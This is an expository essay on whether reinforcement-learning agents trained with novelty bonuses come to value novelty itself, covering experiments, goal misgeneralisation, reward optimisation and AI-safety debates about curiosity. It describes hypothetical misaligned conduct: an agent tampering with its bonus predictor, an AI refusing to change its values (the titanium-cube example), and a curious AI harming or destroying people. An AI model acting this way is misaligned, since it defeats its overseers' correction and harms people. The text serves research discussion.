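Researchers can show that an agent optimises the bonus by changing only β, the bonus's weight, and checking whether the agent gives up more task reward for the bonus as β rises. The evidence that agents do this is already good. For example, a trained Never Give Up network plays *Boxing* almost perfectly at β = 0 and badly at β = 0.3.

To show that an agent aims at novelty, researchers would have to separate novelty from whatever usually came with it. Suppose an agent earned most of its bonuses by going through doors. Researchers could stop its training and put it in a maze where the doors lead back to familiar rooms and the new rooms lie behind gaps in the wall. If the agent has a memory and aims at novelty, it should learn to prefer the gaps during the episode, whereas an agent that has only learned to go through doors will keep doing so.

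An agent has to detect novelty to pursue it, and memory helps it do so. The bonus in random network distillation (RND) depends on everything the predictor network has trained on, but the policy doesn't receive that history. A policy that receives only the current screen can't distinguish its first visit to a room from its fiftieth. It may have learned to visit certain rooms because they were new at the time, and it will keep visiting them after they stop being new. Never Give Up is a better candidate for an agent that aims at novelty in general, because it has a memory and receives its last intrinsic reward as an input.

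To test whether novelty seeking persists, researchers would switch the bonus off, continue training on the task, and measure how often the agent still goes out of its way to reach something new. They would need to compare this agent with one that never had a bonus and one that kept it. Switching the bonus off without further training would show very little, because in most of these agents the bonus changes the policy only through learning.

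### After the bonus is switched off

The closest experiment is Forbes and colleagues' test of PIES on *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the agent's scores collapsed as the bonus faded out. But a score doesn't measure novelty seeking. The agent may have stopped exploring, or kept exploring but lost the skills it needed to survive. Andres and colleagues lowered the bonus's weight to about 1% of its starting value in some of their schedules, but they too measured task performance.

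A simple calculation suggests what to expect. Suppose that the bonus is gone, and that the agent still takes a detour past a place that used to be novel. It does so with probability p, and the detour lowers its task return by c. A plain policy-gradient update then weakens the agent's preference for the detour at a rate proportional to

p·(1 − p)·c

If the detour doesn't reduce the agent's task reward, c is zero and nothing trains the habit away. An agent that has already collected all the task reward it can reach could keep its old habits indefinitely, although random drift or PPO's entropy term may eventually disrupt them.

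A cheap habit fades slowly. At γ = 0.999, a ten-step detour on the way to a goal lowers the goal's value by only 1%. A strong habit also fades slowly, because the agent rarely tries the alternative. At p = 0.5 the product p·(1 − p) is 0.25, and at p = 0.99 it is about 0.01. Bringing a habit down from 99% to 50% takes about eight times as many updates as bringing it down from 90%. (Standardising the advantages can speed this up considerably.)

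We should therefore expect any habit to persist to some extent, whether or not the agent aims at novelty. A convincing experiment would have to run for a long time and offer the agent new things to explore, not only the places that were new during training.

Psychologists have faced a similar question about animals. According to Singh, Lewis and colleagues, the evidence went against an influential theory that animals explore only because exploring has previously led to food, safety or some other basic need. Children explore very soon after birth, before they have had much chance to learn such a connection. Hungry rats will sometimes explore an unfamiliar space instead of eating, and will cross electrified grids to explore. The opportunity to explore also keeps its effect without being regularly paired with a more basic reward, whereas a learned reward loses its effect without such pairing.

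These findings suggest that animals evolved to find exploring rewarding. They do not show that curiosity would persist without that reward, because nobody removed it. A comparable artificial agent would be one whose designers leave the bonus on for its whole life.

### Whether reward becomes a goal

An agent could also value the bonus more literally, by pursuing the number itself. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, discusses this possibility for rewards in general in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward. For a novelty bonus, the matching test would have the agent choose between entering a new room that gives no bonus and tampering with the RND predictor so that its error stays high.

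Turner argues that reinforcement learning doesn't generally produce reward optimisers. In his example, a designer rewards a robot for putting trash in a bin. As it does so, its network is responding to the trash, so the reward strengthens the parts that recognise trash and pick it up. Later, the robot may learn that pressing a button delivers the reward directly. But its training hasn't strengthened a tendency to act for the sake of the reward, so it has no particular reason to press the button. By the same reasoning, an RND bonus strengthens whatever led the agent to unfamiliar screens, such as opening doors.

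One objection is that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, so it should eventually select agents that pursue reward. Turner replies that training selects just as strongly for everything that always comes with the reward. If the rewarded goal is the only red object in the environment, training favours agents that reach red objects as much as agents that pursue reward.

Another objection comes from convergence theorems, which show that some algorithms are certain to find the policy that maximises reward, given enough experience of every action. An agent trained this way would walk round the bonus loop forever whenever the weighted bonus is above the threshold, whatever is going on inside it. Turner replies that agents in complex environments never try everything, so the theorems do not apply to them. That seems right for large problems, but the theorems can apply in a small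 grid world, where his distinction makes little difference to behaviour within the training environment.

Turner's essay covers only methods like PPO, which adjust a policy directly without planning. *When is reward ever the optimization target* recounts the writer Gwern's argument that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. The argument is strongest for agents that plan, since they may compare possible futures by predicted reward. If such an agent learns to predict r_ext + β·r_int, it chooses its actions partly for the predicted bonus.

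Turner has since accepted that language models need separate treatment, because they are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins. Reinforcement learning could then strengthen thoughts about reward that are already there. He now thinks it more likely than he did in 2022 that a model will pursue its reward signal, but he still predicts that ordinary training alone will not cause this.

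*Two notions of a goal* separates the process that shapes an agent from the agent's own choice of actions, and much of this dispute depends on which one we mean. If an agent stops training before deployment, only its choice of actions continues, so the bonus can then affect its behavior only through what the agent has already learned. An agent that keeps learning may still receive the bonus, which may keep reinforcing its novelty seeking.

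### Evidence from goal misgeneralisation

Agents can learn an aim that differs from the one their reward was meant to teach. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco and colleagues trained agents in Procgen, a set of games with randomly generated levels, and then tested them in slightly modified games. Some agents still acted competently but pursued the wrong goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) distinguishes this from capability failures, in which an agent acts incompetently in a new situation.

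*AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025) describes an experiment in which a small neural network learned to find cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the top right area. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent walked past it towards the top right corner. It had learned something like "go to the top right, and once there, look for the cheese".

The maze result shows that an agent's behaviour can keep tracking something that accompanied the reward in training, even when the two no longer occur together. The agent had no novelty bonus, so the result doesn't show that bonuses make agents value novelty. But it does suggest that an agent trained with a novelty bonus may learn to pursue something other than novelty, such as doors or narrow escapes, and that an agent trained on the task alone may learn to seek novelty if exploring usually helped with the task.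 We therefore can't infer an agent's aims from whether its reward included a bonus.

Langosco and colleagues found that more varied training levels can reduce the problem, because the agent then sees cases where the reward and the features that usually accompany it occur separately. But a few of these cases may not be enough. Suppose the cheese is outside the corner in ten of 1,000 mazes. An agent that always goes to the corner still succeeds in 99% of the mazes, so training that stops within 1% of the best average score may never correct it.

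*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes a different training objective, which is to minimise the agent's largest expected regret. An agent's regret in a maze is the best possible return there minus its own. This objective emphasises the ten unusual mazes, where the corner-seeking agent fails completely. The paper proves that goal misgeneralisation is possible when an agent approximately maximises its average return, but not when it approximately minimises its largest expected regret. In grid worlds, current regret-based methods were more robust than ordinary training on random levels, although they did not always find the policy the theorem describes.

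For an agent with a bonus, the method's results would depend largely on which reward defines regret. If regret is based on the task reward alone, the method should expose an agent that prefers novelty to the task. If it is based on the sum of both rewards, ignoring novelty would add to the agent's regret.

Greater skill doesn't necessarily correct an agent's goals either. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* considers an agent that plans with one model of how the world works and another of how much reward each outcome brings. If the reward model is biased, improving the world model makes the agent better at pursuing the wrong thing. An agent whose reward model overrates novelty would likewise get better at finding novelty.

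### Will designers build curiosity in?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, expects developers to write a curiosity term into the reward function of advanced AI systems, as some already do for games. He thinks such systems will need it to learn in complex environments. He also thinks it makes them less safe, because an AI might satisfy its curiosity at the expense of things people value. He gives the example of an AI that could save someone from a burning house, but is also curious to see how people behave when they are on fire.

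Byrnes does not think the curiosity term has to stay. People read boring books when they need the information, and a sufficiently capable AI could likewise look for information because it helps with the task. Developers could then perhaps switch off the curiosity term without making the system less capable. One objection is that conditions change, and an AI without curiosity might fail to notice, say, a nearby fire hose. Byrnes compares this objection to arguing that a chess program needs a separate reward for keeping its queen. AlphaZero had no such reward and learned when the queen matters from winning and losing games.

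His suggestion works only if the agent stops seeking novelty, or at least does so harmlessly, once the reward for novelty ends. This claim has the least experimental evidence. Training on the task should eventually remove curiosity that lowers the task reward, but habits that barely affect that reward could last, and they might hurt performance in a situation that training did not cover.

His premise that advanced systems will need curiosity is also open to dispute. Many copies of an AI can pool their experience and learn from records of what people have already tried. Different copies can also commit to different guesses about the world, so the group explores widely even if no copy seeks novelty. The Atari results give each side some support. R2D2 with a bandit and no bonus reached at least the human score in all but three games, and those three were hard exploration games.

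Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, addresses a different question, whether a highly capable AI would have to value curiosity as an end. He argues that it would not. An effective AI has to investigate things it doesn't understand, but it can do so by estimating how useful the information is likely to be. This is the same idea as the value of information in Lidayan and colleagues' account of bonuses. Soares makes the argument most fully in *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky.

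Soares and Yudkowsky argue that such an estimate could replace curiosity even when the benefit is impossible to foresee. Someone who digs up an odd patch of earth out of curiosity might find buried treasure, but an AI could learn from many past cases how often such digging finds something valuable. If digging costs $1 and one odd patch in 50 hides something worth $100, digging gains $1 on average. An AI with this estimate will dig, and it will stop if the odds fall below one in 100.

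They also argue that an AI without a drive for curiosity would have no reason to give itself one. They compare adding the drive to taking a drug that makes opening car doors delightful. The drug wouldn't help someone get their shopping done, and might get in the way.

But a system can't make such estimates early in training, before it is capable enough, and a curiosity reward is one of the known ways to get it through that stage. *If Anyone Builds It* acknowledges in a footnote that an AI rewarded early on for random exploration might develop lasting instincts and desires related to the value of information. So Soares and Byrnes disagree less than it first appears, because Byrnes is mostly concerned with how a system learns and Soares with what a very capable system needs.

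Soares and Yudkowsky add that an AI that starts out with a curiosity drive might well replace it with a more efficient calculation. This is hard to reconcile with their example of an AI that wants only to make titanium cubes and refuses to become one that wants happiness, because fewer cubes would result. An AI that valued novelty for its own sake would have the same reason to keep that value, since giving it up would lead to less novelty. Their prediction makes more sense for an AI whose curiosity is a habit or impulse it doesn't endorse.

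### Why a limited agent may need a lasting bonus

A designer may have good reason to leave the bonus on, although lasting curiosity has so far appeared mainly as a side effect that designers would want to avoid. When Singh, Lewis and colleagues searched for the best reward function, they found that it was not the one equal to the designer's measure of success, which they called fitness.

One of their experiments simulates a bird looking for worms on a 3×3 grid. Each row is a dead-end corridor, and one of the corridors has a worm at its right-hand end. When the bird eats the worm, a new one appears at the right-hand end of one of the other two corridors. The bird can see a worm only when they are in the same square. The bird's fitness is the number of worms it eats in 10,000 steps.

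The bird learns a model of its surroundings and plans with it at every step. However, the model assumes that what the bird sees now is all there is to know. It doesn't keep track of which corridors the bird has just checked, and it wrongly predicts food in places where the bird has found food before. The reward is a weighted sum of eating and a bonus for actions the bird has not taken recently:

r = β_F·(1 if it has just eaten, otherwise 0) + β_c·(1 − 1/c)

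Here c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same state. The bonus is 0 for an action repeated immediately and 0.9 after ten steps. The bonus never disappears permanently, because it recovers whenever the bird does something else for a while.

| Reward | β_F | β_c | Worms eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random behaviour) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Eating only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
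| Best combination found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

Across 200 simulated environments, a bird rewarded only for eating got stuck and ate an average of about one worm in its life, far fewer than a bird that moved at random. The best reward gave the bonus about 6.7 times the weight of eating, a ratio usually written as β.

The bonus makes up for the bird's lack of memory. A bird that remembered which corridors it had checked could eat a worm about every nine steps, or roughly 1,100 in its lifetime. Giving it a memory would therefore help more than the best bonus, but if the designer can't do that, a permanent bonus is far better than none.

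Policy-invariant bonuses would not solve this bird's problem, because it needs a bonus that permanently changes what it does. Singh, Lewis and colleagues point out that preserving the optimal policy is of limited use to an agent that can't reach it.

The bird also shows that an agent can aim at novelty without keeping that aim once the bonus is gone. It plans from the reward function at every step, so it explicitly counts the bonus when deciding where to go. If the designer set β_c to zero, the bird's next plan would ignore recency. A PPO agent may never represent novelty at all, but its novelty seeking can last longer because training has to undo its habits gradually.

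A useful extra reward can still have the wrong weight. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) describes an earlier experiment in which the agent's fitness depended only on eating, but it could not eat while thirsty. The best reward function penalised thirst by 0.04, and only a narrow range of penalties did better than a reward based on food alone. With a much stronger incentive to drink, the agent was seldom thirsty but didn't eat often enough.

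*Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis) and *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Lewis and Singh, 2010) both conclude that designers of limited agents can benefit from giving them goals different from the designers' own. The argument depends on the agents being limited. Singh, Lewis and colleagues cite a related result in economics by Samuelson and Swinkels, who found that an agent that fully understands the world does best when it values only the final goal. As agents become more capable, the case for a lasting bonus should get weaker, at least in environments they understand well.

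### Curiosity as the main goal

Elon Musk has argued that advanced AI would be safer if curiosity were one of its main goals. When he launched xAI in July 2023, he said the company would try to build a "maximally curious" AI that seeks to understand the universe. He expected such an AI to be favourable to humanity, because a universe with people in it is more interesting than one without. In November 2025, on Nikhil Kamath's podcast, he named truth, beauty and curiosity as the three most important things for AI.

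People are complex and hard to predict, and an AI that destroyed them could learn nothing more from watching them. An AI that wanted to keep learning might therefore avoid destroying what it did not yet understand.

However, an AI that finds people interesting might still treat them badly. It could learn a great deal about them by harming them, as in Byrnes's example of the fire. A curious AI might also destroy people before discovering that they were interesting. Soares objects that keeping humanity around is not the most efficient way to satisfy a curiosity drive. The AI might learn more per unit of energy from systems it had designed for the purpose, or from studying a few people.

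The outcome would also depend on how the designer measured curiosity. If the AI received a bonus for prediction errors, it could earn more by watching random static than by watching a city. If the bonus were for learning progress, the AI would earn it from observing people only while its model of them kept improving. A count-based bonus would reward any arrangement of matter that the AI had not seen before. With the last two, the reward for leaving people as they are would shrink as they became familiar. A fading bonus is useful in a game because the task reward then guides the agent, but this AI would have no other reward.

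A designer could add a second goal or limit the resources that the AI spends on any one investigation. A second goal would again need a weight, and a limit would need a precise definition of one investigation. The designer would also have to make sure that the AI learned to aim at understanding, rather than at something that accompanied it during training.

### Compromises between goals

An agent that came to value novelty would probably value other things as well. Kokotajlo describes two ways that goals might combine in Agent-3, a fictional AI from the AI 2027 scenario, which he wrote with other forecasters. In a weighted compromise, the AI always cares about both goals and gives up some of one to get more of the other. In an if-else compromise, it pursues one goal in some situations and another goal in the rest.

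He lists curiosity among instrumentally convergent goals, which help with many different tasks. Because learning important things is often useful, an AI might be reinforced for it so regularly that it comes to value learning as an end, even without a novelty bonus. He counters that such goals are only a small and rather specific group among all the things that correlate with reward in training.

Three of the forecasters estimated how likely each of these was to feature prominently in a correct account of Agent-3's goals:

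| | Daniel Kokotajlo | Thomas Larsen | Eli Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxies for reward and instrumentally convergent goals | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Weighted compromise | 40% | 90% | 80% |
| If-else compromise | 80% | 90% | 80% |

The probabilities can add up to more than 100% because several answers can be right at once. The first row covers many goals besides curiosity, including a drive to gather resources, so none of these numbers is an estimate of how likely an AI is to value novelty. The people who made these guesses describe themselves as extremely uncertain.

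β sets the bonus's weight in the training objective, but the agent may learn a weighted compromise with a different weight, or no weighted compromise at all. The maze agent learned an if-else rule even though it trained on a single reward. Never Give Up trains on many weighted sums, but its designers can switch it to its task-only policy by changing one input, so the network as a whole is closer to an if-else compromise.

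Researchers could test whether a trained agent weighs novelty against reaching its goal, or explores only until it sees the goal and then heads straight for it. They could offer the agent a new room on the way to its goal and make the detour longer each time. An agent that weighs the two should visit the room when the detour is short and skip it when the detour is long. An agent that switches from exploring to pursuing the goal would ignore the detour's length.
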